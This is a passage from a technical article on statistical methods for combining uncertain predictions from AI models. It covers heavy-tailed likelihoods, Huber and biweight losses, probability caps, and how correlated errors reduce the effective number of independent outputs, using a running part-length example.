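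The most likely length is now a weighted average of the estimates, but the weights depend on the length, so we alternate between calculating the weights and updating the length. Starting from 13.02 with a scale of 0.5, we get 10.30 after the first round and 10.06 after the second, and the result settles at 10.04. The four estimates near 10 then have weights between 1.17 and 1.25, while the estimate of 25 has a weight of 0.0056. Leaving out the 25 gives 10.02, so including it still moves the answer by about 0.02 centimetres.

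The pull $w(r)\,r$ rises until $r=\sqrt{\nu}$ and then falls, so with $\nu = 4$ an estimate two scale units away pulls hardest. The pull of a distant estimate also barely depends on its reported spread. With distances in centimetres, the pull is $(\nu+1)(x-\theta)/(\nu\sigma^2+(x-\theta)^2)$, and the term with $\sigma$ hardly matters when $x$ is far from $\theta$. If the system reports a standard deviation of 0.05 for its estimate of 25, the combined estimate is still 10.04, whereas the normal calculation gave 24.42.

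The same weight also follows from treating the reported variance as uncertain. Suppose each error is normal with variance $\sigma^2/\lambda$ instead of $\sigma^2$, where $\lambda$ is unknown for any particular prediction. If $\lambda$ follows a gamma distribution with shape and rate both $\nu/2$, its mean is 1, and averaging the normal density over that distribution gives exactly Student's t. Given an error of $r$, the expected value of $\lambda$ is $(\nu+1)/(\nu+r^2)$, which is the weight above. Using the t likelihood therefore amounts to treating each confidence report as a guess about the spread and revising it once the error is known. For the estimate of 25, the reported spread of 0.5 becomes about 6.7.

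A t distribution with $\nu = 4$ and a scale of 0.5 has a standard deviation of 0.71, so using a well-calibrated report directly as the scale makes the model a little too cautious. Gagnon and Hayashi (2023), in *Theoretical properties of Bayesian Student-t linear regression*, derive an equation for the scale that best fits normal errors. For $\nu = 4$, the solution is about 83% of the true standard deviation, or 0.42 here. Using 0.42 instead of 0.5 would change the combined length by less than 0.01.

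### Other ways to limit the pull

Student's t is one of several curves that limit the pull of a large error. The table compares five methods on the running example, with the scale fixed at 0.5. "Pull" is the slope of the loss at each standardised error, normalised so that the normal curve's pull equals the error.

| Method | Pull at 1 | Pull at 3 | Pull at 10 | Pull at 30 | Estimate with 25 | Estimate with 250 |
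|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.00 | 3.00 | 10.00 | 30.00 | 13.02 | 58.02 |
| Huber loss, $k = 1.345$ | 1.00 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 10.19 | 10.19 |
| Mixture, 5% bad | 0.99 | 2.07 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 10.06 | 10.63 |
| Student's t, $\nu = 4$ | 1.00 | 1.15 | 0.48 | 0.17 | 10.04 | 10.02 |
| Tukey's biweight, $k = 4.685$ | 0.91 | 1.04 | 0 | 0 | 10.02 | 10.02 |

The Huber loss is $r^2/2$ for an error $r$ of size up to a threshold $k$ and $k|r| - k^2/2$ beyond it, so the pull grows in proportion to the error until it reaches $k$ and then stays there. An outlier therefore can't pull harder than a moderately large error. The loss is convex, so there is no risk of getting stuck at an answer worse than the best one. Gagnon and Desgagné still consider the loss too steep, because an outlier keeps its full pull at any distance.

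A contamination mixture assumes that most predictions are good and a few are bad. *Bayesian Robustness to Outliers in Linear Regression and Ratio Estimation* (Desgagné and Gagnon, 2016) credits Box and Tiao with introducing such a model in 1968. In the table, 95% of errors follow the reported spread and 5% have a spread ten times as large. The model calculates the probability that each prediction is bad, which is 31% for an error of three and 94% for an error of four, and reduces the prediction's weight accordingly. But even a prediction known to be bad keeps a weight of 1/100, because the bad errors are also assumed to be normal. Its pull therefore starts growing again as the error increases, and the estimate rises to 10.63 when the outlier is 250. Giving the bad errors a distribution with heavier tails prevents this. The probabilities also help in deciding which predictions to check.

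A weighted likelihood raises each prediction's likelihood to a power, which is smaller for predictions far from the rest. For a normal curve, a power of $w$ has the same effect on the estimate as dividing the variance by $w$. Desgagné and Gagnon describe a method of this kind by Peña, Zamar and Yan, who proved that outliers can change the posterior only by a bounded amount. The weighted observation likelihood filter applies such weights to each new measurement, and later simulations test it on tracking problems.

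Outright rejection gives an outlier no weight. Tukey's biweight does this smoothly, with a loss that levels off at 4.685 scale units. No probability distribution can behave this way, because a density that stays at the same positive height forever has infinite total area. Gagnon and Desgagné therefore use generalised Bayesian updating, which multiplies the prior by $e^{-\text{loss}}$ without requiring the loss to come from a distribution. Without a likelihood, nothing fixes how fast the posterior should narrow, and their first intervals were far too wide, so they tempered the loss with a power chosen to give the right spread.

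Gagnon and Desgagné compare the methods on data from an experiment on rats, which relates the time an animal took to pass through a box to the number of electric shocks. The normal model gives a slope of −0.61. The biweight version gives −0.41, with a 95% interval from −0.49 to −0.34, which is close to the slope the normal model gives once the outliers are removed. A proper distribution with extremely heavy tails still let the outliers pull the line noticeably, because there were many of them and they were not very far away. In ordinary cases, with fewer or more distant outliers, they don't expect much difference between the methods.

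*A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* (2025) also favours robust losses over more complicated models. It extends two measures from classical statistics to whole posteriors. The influence function describes how the result responds to one observation, and the breakdown point is the share of bad observations the method can handle. The pulls in the table are influence functions up to a constant. They don't measure the breakdown point, which depends on whether the scale is known.

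### A cap on reported probabilities

Reports about right-or-wrong answers need a different treatment, since there is no distance to measure. Suppose a system judges whether a claim is true and reports a probability $p$ that its judgment is right. Allow a small chance $\varepsilon$ that the report is worthless, in which case the judgment is right half the time by luck. The probability that the judgment is right is then

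$$p' = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \frac{\varepsilon}{2}$$

The odds are $p'/(1-p')$. They are highest when the system reports complete certainty, so $p = 1$:

$$\frac{1-\varepsilon/2}{\varepsilon/2} = \frac{2-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

Setting $\varepsilon = 0.05$ caps the odds from any single report at 39:1. Modest reports barely change; for example, 90% becomes 88%. The odds from a 99% report fall from 99:1 to 28:1, and those from a 99.99% report fall from 9,999:1 to just under 39:1.

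Suppose four independent reports each give an 80% probability that a claim is true, and a fifth gives a 99.99% probability that it is false. With even prior odds, Bayesian updating multiplies the odds from each report. If the reports are taken at face value, the combined odds are 4 × 4 × 4 × 4, or 256, to 9,999, which is a 2.5% chance that the claim is true. With the cap, each 80% report counts for 3.65 to 1 in favor of the claim and the fifth counts for 38.8 to 1 against it, so the chance that the claim is true is 82%.

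We can estimate $\varepsilon$ from the system's past answers. If a system is wrong 2.5% of the time when it reports near-certainty, then $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, because half of the worthless reports are right by luck. The cap depends on what we assume about bad reports. If a bad report tends to favour the wrong answer, as when a system misreads a question and answers the opposite one, the chance of being right becomes $(1-\varepsilon)p+\varepsilon(1-p)$ and the cap falls to 19 to 1. If there are four possible answers and a worthless report picks one at random, the odds of the favoured answer against any one of the others can reach 77 to 1.

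This cap works like the Huber loss. As a report's confidence rises, the evidence it provides levels off but never shrinks, whereas Student's t almost completely discounts a sufficiently extreme estimate. Two independent reports can together provide evidence of up to 39 × 39, or 1,521 to 1. If one fault makes both reports give the same worthless answer, together they should count for no more than 39 to 1.

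### How heavy tails settle a conflict

Bruno de Finetti proposed handling outliers with heavy-tailed distributions in 1961, and a formal theory followed in the 1970s. The simplest case has two sources. Suppose earlier measurements give a prior centred on 10 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a new prediction is 25 with the same standard deviation. If both distributions are normal, the posterior is centred on 17.5 with a standard deviation of 0.35, which makes it narrower than either source's distribution but far from both 10 and 25.

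In 1973, Dawid worked out when one source is ignored in favor of the other. Hayashi (2021) recounts in *Bayesian Analysis on Limiting the Student-t Linear Regression Model* that an observation whose distribution has heavy enough tails is automatically ignored when it is far from the prior. If the prior in the example is normal and the new prediction has a t distribution with $\nu = 4$, the posterior peaks at 10.08. If the prior has the t distribution and the prediction is normal, the peak is at 24.92. Choosing the tails therefore means deciding in advance which source to trust if they disagree. O'Hagan gave conditions in 1979 that are easier to check, and later introduced a measure called credence for the strength of a source in such a conflict.

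For a t distribution, credence is $\nu + 1$, the power at which the tail falls. Hayashi explains that the credences of observations close to each other add up. In the running example with $\nu = 4$, the four sensible estimates have a combined credence of 20, and the stray estimate of 25 has a credence of 5. The likelihood has a second peak near 25, about $3 \times 10^{17}$ times lower than the peak near 10. If the stray estimate moved further away, the ratio between the peak heights would grow roughly as the fifteenth power of its distance from the others, because the difference in credence is $20 - 5 = 15$.

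Andrade and O'Hagan (2011) extended the theory to problems where both the location and the scale are unknown. O'Hagan and Pericchi (2012), in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, warned that the results did not begin to cover the complexity of models in everyday use. Much of the work since then has tried to cover more of these models. Gagnon (2025), in *Simple proof of robustness for Bayesian heavy-tailed linear regression models*, gives a short proof for linear regression that covers Student's t and a wide class of heavier-tailed curves. Pia and Vanhatalo (2026), in *On Asymptotic Outlier Rejection in Bayesian Mixed Poisson Regression Models*, examine the question for models of counts.

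Outliers are harder to handle when predictions have several coordinates, such as a position in space. *Outlier-Robust Bayesian Multivariate Analysis with Correlation-Intact Sandwich Mixture* (2025) proves that the usual multivariate heavy-tailed models don't reject outliers completely, even in the limit, and proposes one that does. All of these theorems apply to the limit as outliers move infinitely far away. They guarantee less about an estimate that is four or five scale units off, which can't be identified as wrong with certainty.

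### When the scale is unknown

So far, the scale was fixed at 0.5. If the reported spreads are missing or untrustworthy, one has to estimate $\sigma$ from the predictions themselves, and Student's t then rejects an outlier only partly. The reason is visible in the likelihood of a very distant observation $x$:

$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\left(1+\frac{(x-\theta)^2}{\nu\sigma^2}\right)^{-(\nu+1)/2} \approx \; \sigma^{\nu} \times \text{a factor that depends only on } x \text{ and } \nu$$

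The length $\theta$ has dropped out, so the outlier no longer pulls the estimate of $\theta$. But a factor of $\sigma^\nu$ remains, which gives more weight to large values of the scale. Researchers call this partial robustness, as opposed to whole robustness, where the outlier has no effect at all.

Gagnon and Hayashi measured this remaining effect by simulating 20 points around a straight line and moving one of them infinitely far away. The slope hardly changed, but its standard deviation was larger than when the outlier was left out: 0.037 instead of 0.035 with $\nu = 1$, 0.045 instead of 0.038 with $\nu = 4$, and 0.072 instead of 0.040 with $\nu = 10$.

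Each outlier contributes a factor of $\sigma^\nu$, while each good observation contributes roughly $1/\sigma$ when the scale is large. The good observations therefore keep the scale from growing too large only if they outnumber the outliers by more than $\nu$ to one. Gagnon states this as a requirement that the share of outliers stay below $1/(\nu+1)$, which is half for $\nu = 1$, a fifth for $\nu = 4$ and an eleventh for $\nu = 10$.

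Gagnon tested the limit on 20 points with $\nu = 10$. One outlier, 5% of the data, had little effect. Three outliers, 15% of the data, pulled the estimated slope toward them almost as much as they did under a normal curve.

The part-length example has one outlier in five, exactly on the limit for $\nu = 4$. The most likely scale given these five numbers alone is about 1.3, while the four good estimates alone would give 0.18. Moving the outlier from 25 to 250 raises the scale to about 5. The estimated length stays near 10.1 in both cases, but the uncertainty around it becomes meaningless. For one outlier and a standard uninformative prior, Hayashi's condition reduces to $\nu < n-2$, so five runs require $\nu < 3$. With $\nu = 2$, the most likely scale is 0.29 however far away the outlier is. Keeping $\nu = 4$ would require at least seven runs, or outside information about the scale.

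A calibrated confidence report provides such outside information. If the reported spreads are reliable, or if a correction factor comes from a separate calibration set, $\sigma$ is known and the factor $\sigma^\nu$ is a constant. This is a good reason to recalibrate before combining predictions and to avoid estimating the correction from the few predictions that may contain the outlier.

Heavier tails can also remove the trace. A density that fell exactly as $1/|r|$ would make $\sigma$ cancel, since $\frac{1}{\sigma}\cdot\frac{\sigma}{|x|} = \frac{1}{|x|}$, but its total area would be infinite. The log-Pareto-tailed normal distribution avoids this by following the normal curve in the middle and then falling as $1/(|r|(\ln|r|)^{\lambda})$, with $\lambda$ above 1. The logarithm makes the area finite, and the effect of $\sigma$ inside the logarithm fades as the outlier moves away.

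Under a log-Pareto-tailed distribution, an outlier's influence on the scale fades slowly as the outlier moves away. In a common version with 90% of its probability in the normal part, the likelihood of an outlier 30 units from the rest is 1.8 times as high with a scale of 2 as with a scale of 1. The ratio is still 1.3 when the outlier is 1,000 units away. Under Student's t with $\nu = 4$, the ratio at 30 units is 15.

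In return, these tails tolerate more outliers. Desgagné and Gagnon prove that, for a line through the origin, the good observations need only be the largest group. In a sample of 25, the model can reject 12 outliers on one side, or 16 if eight are too high and eight too low. In their simulations without outliers, the model did as well as the normal model. The main drawback is that the curve has a kink where the tail begins, which can slow standard sampling methods. Student's t is smooth, and Gagnon notes that with $\nu$ around 4 its results are often about as robust in practice.

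### Choosing the degrees of freedom

Lowering $\nu$ gives better protection against outliers but makes poorer use of clean data. Gagnon and Hayashi find values around 4 suitable in general. The alternative is to estimate $\nu$ from data, and *Robust Regression with Student's T* (Ng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of doing so.

One simulation estimated four coefficients from 21 observations, with errors drawn from a t distribution with $\nu = 2$. Fixing $\nu$ at 3 gave the most accurate coefficients, slightly better than fixing it at the true value. Estimating $\nu$ did about as well, and the Huber loss did marginally better than estimating $\nu$. When the errors were normal, ordinary least squares was the most accurate, as expected, and the best of the versions that estimated $\nu$ came close to it.

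Estimation failed in some harder cases. With 300 observations and 80 coefficients, Ng and colleagues replaced up to 30% of the responses with the values 5 and −5. At 10%, their preferred estimator beat both least squares and a Huber loss with an automatically chosen threshold. At 30%, it did no better than least squares and worse than the Huber loss. With 100 observations and a true $\nu$ of 2, the calculation itself failed in 3.4% of runs with 40 coefficients and 66.8% of runs with 60.

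Five predictions are far too few to estimate $\nu$, but we can estimate it from a calibration set. No single correction factor worked under a normal curve for the earlier set of 99 accurate reports and one error of 20 standard deviations. Fitting $\nu$ along with the scale lets one curve describe both the ordinary errors and the rare large ones.

One can also check a candidate value of $\nu$ by predicting each observation from the others. If the model is right, the observed values fall evenly across their predicted distributions. *Robust Bayesian Modeling with Adaptive Posterior FDR Control for Large-Scale Data* (Hayashi, 2026) used this check to compare $\nu = 3$ with $\nu = 15$ on gene measurements from 290 people with colorectal cancer. $\nu = 15$ fitted better, so choosing 3 or 4 out of habit would have been more cautious than those data required.

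### What the protection costs

If there are no outliers, a robust method discards some good information. For normal errors and $\nu = 4$, Gagnon and Hayashi put the increase in variance at about 10%, which is like losing one observation in eleven. *Robust high-dimensional Bayesian regression with non-Gaussian errors under global--local shrinkage priors* (2026) shows a larger loss of accuracy in a model with 24 predictors and five responses. Its simulation moved a single value among 120 observations from 0 to 30 standard deviations away. The error of the normal fit rose from 0.38 to 0.66, while that of the robust fit stayed near 0.47. The robust fit's error was about a quarter higher on clean data but lower once the outlier was large.

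The usual reply is that robust methods give up a limited amount of accuracy to protect against unlimited error. That is convincing when outliers are a realistic possibility. More data won't necessarily remove the need for this protection. In another experiment from the same paper, the errors themselves had heavy tails. As the sample grew from 60 to 480, the robust estimate of the errors' spread and correlation improved steadily, while the normal model's error stayed near 3.3.

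Heavy tails can also give the likelihood several peaks. With two estimates of 10 and 25 centimetres, a scale of 0.5 centimetres and $\nu = 4$, the likelihood has two equally high peaks, one near each estimate, and a deep valley at 17.5. Two equally confident estimates produce separate peaks when they are more than $2\sqrt{\nu}$ scale units apart, which is 2 centimetres here. A program that searches for the highest point may stop at whichever peak is nearest to its starting value, and a posterior mean would fall in the valley.

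Two peaks describe this situation fairly, since one of the estimates must be badly wrong and nothing shows which, so it is best to report both. Starting the search from the median, or from several places, reduces the risk of missing the higher peak. The Huber loss avoids the two peaks but gives a less useful answer, because it makes every length across most of the gap between the estimates equally good.

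A third matching estimate is usually enough to decide between two values, perhaps too decisively. If three estimates are exactly 10 and two are exactly 25, the peak at 10 is about 770,000 times as high as the one at 25. A three-to-two majority justifies that much certainty only if the errors are independent, and runs of the same model often share mistakes. *Robustness in the Strategy of Scientific Model Building* (Box, 1979) argues that statisticians should worry about dependence between successive errors as well as about outliers and heavy tails. Student's t weights don't reduce the influence of an error that most of the predictions share.

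Methods that limit an outlier's pull can make the combined estimate worse when the outlier is right. If the true length in the part-length example is 25, the t likelihood gives the only good estimate less than a hundredth of the weight it gives the others. These methods treat distance from the majority as evidence of error, which is reasonable only if a prediction that differs from the majority is more often wrong than right.

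Gagnon (2021), in *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression*, assumes the data can be trusted and gives the heavy tails to the prior instead, so that a surprising observation overrides the earlier belief. This suits a verified measurement that contradicts a model's expectations. It doesn't help when five outputs of the same kind disagree, because there is no independent reason to trust one of them more.

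*Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis* (2025) applies the same idea to the baseball player Roberto Clemente, who had the highest batting average in a well-known data set. Statisticians often improve such averages by moving each one towards the group mean. A normal prior moves the most exceptional player's average the most, whereas with a Cauchy prior, which is Student's t with $\nu = 1$, the adjustment fades for extreme values and an exceptional player's estimate stays close to his own average.

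When we don't know in advance which source to trust, the weights can still show which predictions to check. For example, a prediction with a weight of 0.0056 is worth checking before anyone uses the combined estimate.

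## The mathematics of dependence between successive outputs

The methods so far assume that each output's error is independent of the others. That assumption often fails for outputs of one model, because repeated runs share the same training and often the same photograph or prompt, and each reply in a conversation builds on the ones before it.

### The effective number of outputs

Suppose $N$ outputs estimate the same quantity, each error has variance $\sigma^2$, and any two errors have correlation $\rho$. Measuring $\rho$ requires cases with known answers, so that the errors can be calculated. Agreement alone doesn't show that errors are correlated, because outputs that are all close to the truth also agree.

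The variance of the average is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by $N^2$. There are $N$ variances of $\sigma^2$ and $N(N-1)$ covariances of $\rho\sigma^2$:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar x) = \frac{N\sigma^2 + N(N-1)\rho\sigma^2}{N^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{N}\,\bigl[1+(N-1)\rho\bigr]$$

Independent outputs would give $\sigma^2/N$. The effective number of outputs is therefore

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

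The effective number of independent outputs is $N/(1 + (N-1)\rho)$, where $N$ is the number of outputs and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) takes this formula from Leslie Kish's 1965 work on sampling, and survey statisticians call the denominator the design effect. With $\rho = 0.6$, ten outputs are equivalent to 10/6.4, or about 1.6, independent ones. As $N$ grows, the effective number approaches $1/\rho$, so at this correlation it never exceeds about 1.7.

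The ceiling exists because each error has a part common to all the outputs, with variance $\rho\sigma^2$, and a part specific to that output, with variance $(1-\rho)\sigma^2$. Averaging shrinks only the second part. In the part-length example, the average of the four sensible estimates has a standard deviation of 0.25 if their errors are independent and 0.42 if $\rho = 0.6$. With that correlation, a thousand more runs would reduce it only to 0.39.

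Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, derived such limits for forecasts and expert opinions and called the upper bounds "remarkably low". Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *RoPoLL*, derive the same formula for panels of language models that score texts. They conclude that adding models beyond about $1/\rho$ gains essentially nothing. I think that is too strong when the correlation is low. With $\rho = 0.1$, going from ten outputs to a hundred raises their worth from 5.3 independent outputs to 9.2.

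The formula also covers right-or-wrong answers if we code each wrong answer as 1 and each right answer as 0. If each output is wrong with probability $p$, then given that one output is wrong, another is wrong with probability $p + \rho(1-p)$. For an error rate of 20% and $\rho = 0.6$, this probability is 68%.

### What an average correlation hides

Pairs of real outputs rarely all have the same correlation, so researchers usually put the average correlation over all pairs into the formula. This gives the right variance for an average of equally noisy outputs, but it does not determine how often a majority vote is right.

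Two panels each have five models, and every model is wrong 20% of the time. In the first panel, three models always give the same answer and the other two err independently. Three of the ten pairs have a correlation of 1 and the rest have 0, so the average is 0.3. The three identical models decide every vote, so the majority is wrong 20% of the time. In the second panel, all five models copy a single answer on 30% of questions and err independently on the rest. The average correlation is 0.3 and the effective number is 2.3 in both panels, but the second panel's majority is wrong only 10% of the time.

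An alternative measure uses the eigenvalues $\lambda_l$ of the correlation matrix, which show how much of the variation lies along each independent direction:

$$N_{\text{eff}}^{\text{eig}} = \frac{\left(\sum_l \lambda_l\right)^2}{\sum_l \lambda_l^2}$$

This gives 2.3 for the first panel and 3.7 for the second, so it distinguishes them, but it is the wrong measure for finding the variance of the average. If all pairs have the same correlation $\rho$, it reduces to $N/(1+(N-1)\rho^2)$, which is 2.4 for ten outputs with $\rho = 0.6$ and too high for that purpose.

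Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, report both measures for panels of language models and warn that the effective number computed from the average correlation doesn't predict the accuracy of a majority vote. They describe cases in which errors concentrate in a small group of models, so that the average correlation can fall while majority votes become less reliable.

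Hossain and colleagues also test for a difference without knowing $\rho$ by treating all the votes on a pair of answers as one observation. This works because any dependence between those votes stays inside the observation. In one example, they tested whether ten models voting on 100 pairs of answers favoured the reference answers by more than chance would explain. Treating the 1,000 votes as independent gave a z-score of 2.03, just past the usual threshold of 1.96, while treating each pair as one observation gave 1.52. In 28% of the panels they resampled from that category of questions, only the test that treated votes as independent found a significant difference.

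### Errors that fade over time

In a sequence, neighbouring errors are often more alike than distant ones. The simplest model gives neighbours a correlation of $\varphi$, outputs two steps apart $\varphi^2$, and outputs $k$ steps apart $\varphi^k$. Adding up the covariances as before gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar x) = \frac{\sigma^2}{N}\left[1+2\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\left(1-\frac{k}{N}\right)\varphi^k\right] \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{N}\cdot\frac{1+\varphi}{1-\varphi}$$

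where the approximation holds for long sequences. At a lag-one correlation of 0.9, the last factor is 19, so 100 outputs are worth 100/19, or about 5. The exact sum gives 5.8.

| Outputs | Constant correlation of 0.6 | Constant correlation of 0.2 | Fading, lag-one 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.7 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 4.8 | 5.8 |
| 1,000 | 1.7 | 5.0 | 53 |

When the correlation between errors fades as outputs get further apart, there is no limit to how many independent outputs a long enough sequence can be worth. If the correlation between neighbouring outputs is 0.9, every 19 further outputs add about as much as one independent output. Over a short stretch, though, a fading correlation can be worse than a lower constant one, since ten successive outputs at 0.9 are worth only 1.4 independent outputs. A sequence can also contain both kinds of error, such as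 a slowly drifting error on top of a mistake that the model always makes, and then the constant error limits how many independent outputs the sequence can be worth.

### Calibrated reports, overconfident conclusions

Suppose ten outputs each report an 80% probability that a claim is true, and each report is calibrated, meaning that judgments made with this confidence are right 80% of the time. If the outputs were independent given whether the claim is true, Bayesian updating from even odds would multiply ten factors of 4 and give odds of 1,048,576 to 1. If they are instead copies of one judgment, they are all right together 80% of the time, and the odds should stay at 4 to 1. Recalibrating the individual reports can't correct the inflated odds, because the error comes from multiplying the reports as if they were independent.

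One remedy is to temper each report by raising it to the power $N_{\text{eff}}/N$. With $\rho = 0.6$, the power is 1/6.4, and the combined odds are $4^{10/6.4}$, or about 9 to 1. Equal tempering couldn't move the part-length estimate away from an outlier, but it can correct an overconfident conclusion.

When the outputs estimate a quantity, tempering by this power is exact if their errors are jointly normal with equal variances and equal correlations. The average then contains all the information the outputs provide about the true value, and its variance is $\sigma^2/N_{\text{eff}}$, the same as that of the tempered product of normal curves. In other cases tempering is an approximation, and it can be a poor one for right-or-wrong answers. The table gives the odds that a claim is true for two voting patterns when each output is right 80% of the time.

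| How the errors are linked | Ten outputs say true | Seven say true, three say false |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1,048,576 to 1 | 256 to 1 |
| Tempered for $\rho = 0.6$ | 8.7 to 1 | 2.4 to 1 |
| On 60% of questions, all ten copy one answer | 4.4 to 1 | 256 to 1 |
| Questions vary in difficulty | 10.6 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 |

The last two rows both have a pairwise correlation of exactly 0.6. In the last row, each question's chance of a right answer follows a Beta distribution. In the copying model, a split vote proves that the outputs were not copies this time, so each vote counts in full. In the difficulty model, a split vote suggests that the question is one on which outputs do little better than guessing. Clemen (1987), in *Combining Overlapping Information*, studied experts whose opinions are dependent because they share information, and also reported surprising effects in both normal-distribution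 and yes-or-no settings.

If the outputs differ in precision, a single power for all of them is also wrong. The best weights for jointly normal errors come from the whole covariance matrix $\Sigma$:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\mathbf 1^\top \Sigma^{-1} x}{\mathbf 1^\top \Sigma^{-1}\mathbf 1}$$

Suppose one source has a standard deviation of 0.5 and another has 1, with a correlation of 0.8. The formula gives them weights of 1.33 and −0.33. If they report 10 and 11, the best estimate is 9.67, which lies outside the range of their reports. The noisier source tends to err in the same direction as the other but by more, so its position relative to the other shows which way both are wrong. These weights are fragile because a modest error in the correlation $\rho$ can push the estimate the wrong way.

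Reports can also share a prior. If 80% of the claims in a collection are true and a report is based only on that rate, its 80% confidence is calibrated but adds no evidence about the particular claim. Ten such reports should leave the odds at 4 to 1. Combining reports properly means dividing each report's odds by the prior odds, then multiplying the prior odds once by all the resulting ratios.

### The trust exponent in "Belief at Risk"

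Dixon (2026), in *Belief at Risk*, uses tempering in a filter that tracks the state of the stock market. There are four possible states: risk-on, neutral, risk-off and crisis. Each day a table of transition probabilities turns yesterday's belief into a predicted belief $\tilde b_t$. A language model reads the day's evidence and returns a probability $q_t(s)$ for each state $s$, and the filter combines the two:

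$$b_t(s) \propto q_t(s)^{\eta}\,\tilde b_t(s)$$

The trust exponent $\eta$ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the predicted belief is 10% risk-on, 70% neutral, 10% risk-off and 10% crisis, and the language model gives 5%, 15%, 20% and 60%. With $\eta = 1$, the probability of a crisis rises from 10% to 32%. With $\eta = 0.5$ it rises to 19%, and with $\eta = 0$ the language model's output has no effect on the filter.

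Dixon proves that the updated belief is the one that minimises

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(b\,\|\,\tilde b_t) - \eta\sum_s b(s)\ln q_t(s)$$

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises moving away from the prediction. The second rewards putting weight on states to which the language model assigns high probability, and $\eta$ sets the trade-off between them.

Dixon treats $\eta$ as a fixed setting and suggests a prior for it as a later extension. A fixed exponent weakens each report but doesn't limit the combined weight of many reports that repeat one error. With $\eta = 0.5$, ten copies of an 80% report still give odds of $4^5$, or 1,024 to 1. The exponent that matches the effective number of independent reports is $1/(1+(N-1)\rho)$, which shrinks as reports accumulate. The transition step in Dixon's filter limits the build-up somewhat by letting old evidence fade. The filter also uses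 the language model's probabilities in place of likelihoods, so if those probabilities already account for crises being rare, the filter counts that rarity twice.

### Heavy tails with a shared scale

Student's t limited the influence of the 25-centimetre estimate by treating the variance of each error as uncertain. This worked because each error had its own unknown factor $\lambda$. The likelihood that Ng and colleagues use for regression is therefore a product of separate t densities, one for each observation.

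Now suppose that all the errors share one unknown factor. A badly blurred photograph could have this effect, since it makes the errors of every run larger. With $r_i = (x_i-\theta)/\sigma$, averaging over the shared factor gives the multivariate t distribution:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n\mid\theta) \propto \left(1+\frac{1}{\nu}\sum_{i=1}^n r_i^2\right)^{-(\nu+n)/2}$$

The right-hand side falls whenever $\sum r_i^2$ rises, so the most likely $\theta$ is the one with the smallest sum of squares. This is the ordinary least-squares estimate, which is again 13.02 in the running example.

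Arnold Zellner proposed regression with multivariate t errors in 1976, and the model attracted attention because it seemed to allow for heavy tails. Breusch, Robertson and Welsh (1997), in *The emperor's new clothes*, showed that it is indistinguishable from the normal model for statistical inference, and called the claims of robustness misleading. Osiewalski and Steel (1991), in *Robust Bayesian Inference in Empirical Regression Models*, had already found that the results stay the same under any elliptical distribution, a family that includes the normal and the multivariate t.

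A shared factor gives every estimate the same weight, $(\nu+n)/(\nu+\sum r_i^2)$, so it wrongly discounts the four good estimates as much as the bad one. For the five lengths with $\nu = 4$, this weight is 0.012, which is equivalent to treating all five reported spreads as about nine times too small. The 95% interval around 13.02 widens from about half a centimetre on each side to almost five, and runs from 8.1 to 17.9. This interval reflects the uncertainty better than the one from the normal calculation with fixed spreads.

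The shared factor also makes $\nu$ hard to estimate. Five outputs provide five errors but only one draw of the factor, and one draw provides almost no information about how widely such draws vary. *Posterior inference on the degrees of freedom parameter in multivariate-t regression models* (Chib, Osiewalski and Steel, 1991) gives general conditions under which the posterior for $\nu$ is the same as its prior.

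Measuring correlations would not reveal this problem. Errors with a shared scale can be uncorrelated, because a large error in one output makes a large error in another more probable but does not affect its direction. The formula for the effective number would then count all five outputs in full. *Multivariate Student versus Multivariate Gaussian Regression Models with Application to Finance* (Nguyen, Ruiz-Gazen and colleagues, 2019) compares uncorrelated t errors that share a scale with independent t errors. In the paper's simulations, least squares lost no accuracy when the errors shared a scale, and estimators built for independent t errors had a typical error up to 10% larger. When the errors were independent, the typical error of least squares was up to 48% larger than that of the estimators built for them.

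### When most outputs repeat the error

Assuming independent t errors doesn't help either if most outputs make the same mistake. In the earlier example of three matching estimates against two, the likelihood favoured the majority's value by about 770,000 to 1. If the three runs all return 25 centimetres because they misread one shadow, and the other two correctly return 10, that ratio favours the wrong length. If we knew that the three runs were copies and counted them once, the likelihood would favour 10 by the same factor. Equal tempering can't reverse the preference because it only brings the ratio closer to 1, so getting the right answer depends on knowing which outputs share the mistake.

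Acharya and colleagues point out that if most outputs are bad, they can imitate any pattern, so no robust method can recover the truth without further assumptions about how they fail. Their method combines scores with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the scores, which stays near the truth as long as enough of the scores do. They bound the chance that too many models fail at once, meaning that the share of failures exceeds its expected value by more than $\beta$. If failures are independent, this chance is at most $e^{-N\beta^2/2}$ for $N$ models, or about 1 in 22,000 with $\beta = 0.2$ and 500 models.

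If failures are correlated, the bound becomes $1/(\beta^2 N_{\text{eff}})$. The slack $\beta$ must be below one half, so the bound is under 100% only if $N_{\text{eff}}$ exceeds 4. Since $N_{\text{eff}}$ can't exceed $1/\rho$, the correlation $\rho$ has to be below 0.25 however many models there are. Acharya and colleagues measured correlations of 0.45 to 0.53, which put the bound above 100%, yet they call the guarantee non-trivial for the values used in practice. A sharper inequality could recover a little of the guarantee.

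### When a run of errors looks like a real change

If the quantity itself can change, dependence between outputs also makes it hard to tell a real change from a repeated error. For example, a system might measure a part every minute and return values near 10, then a series of values near 25. Somebody may have swapped the part, or the system may keep measuring the wrong object.

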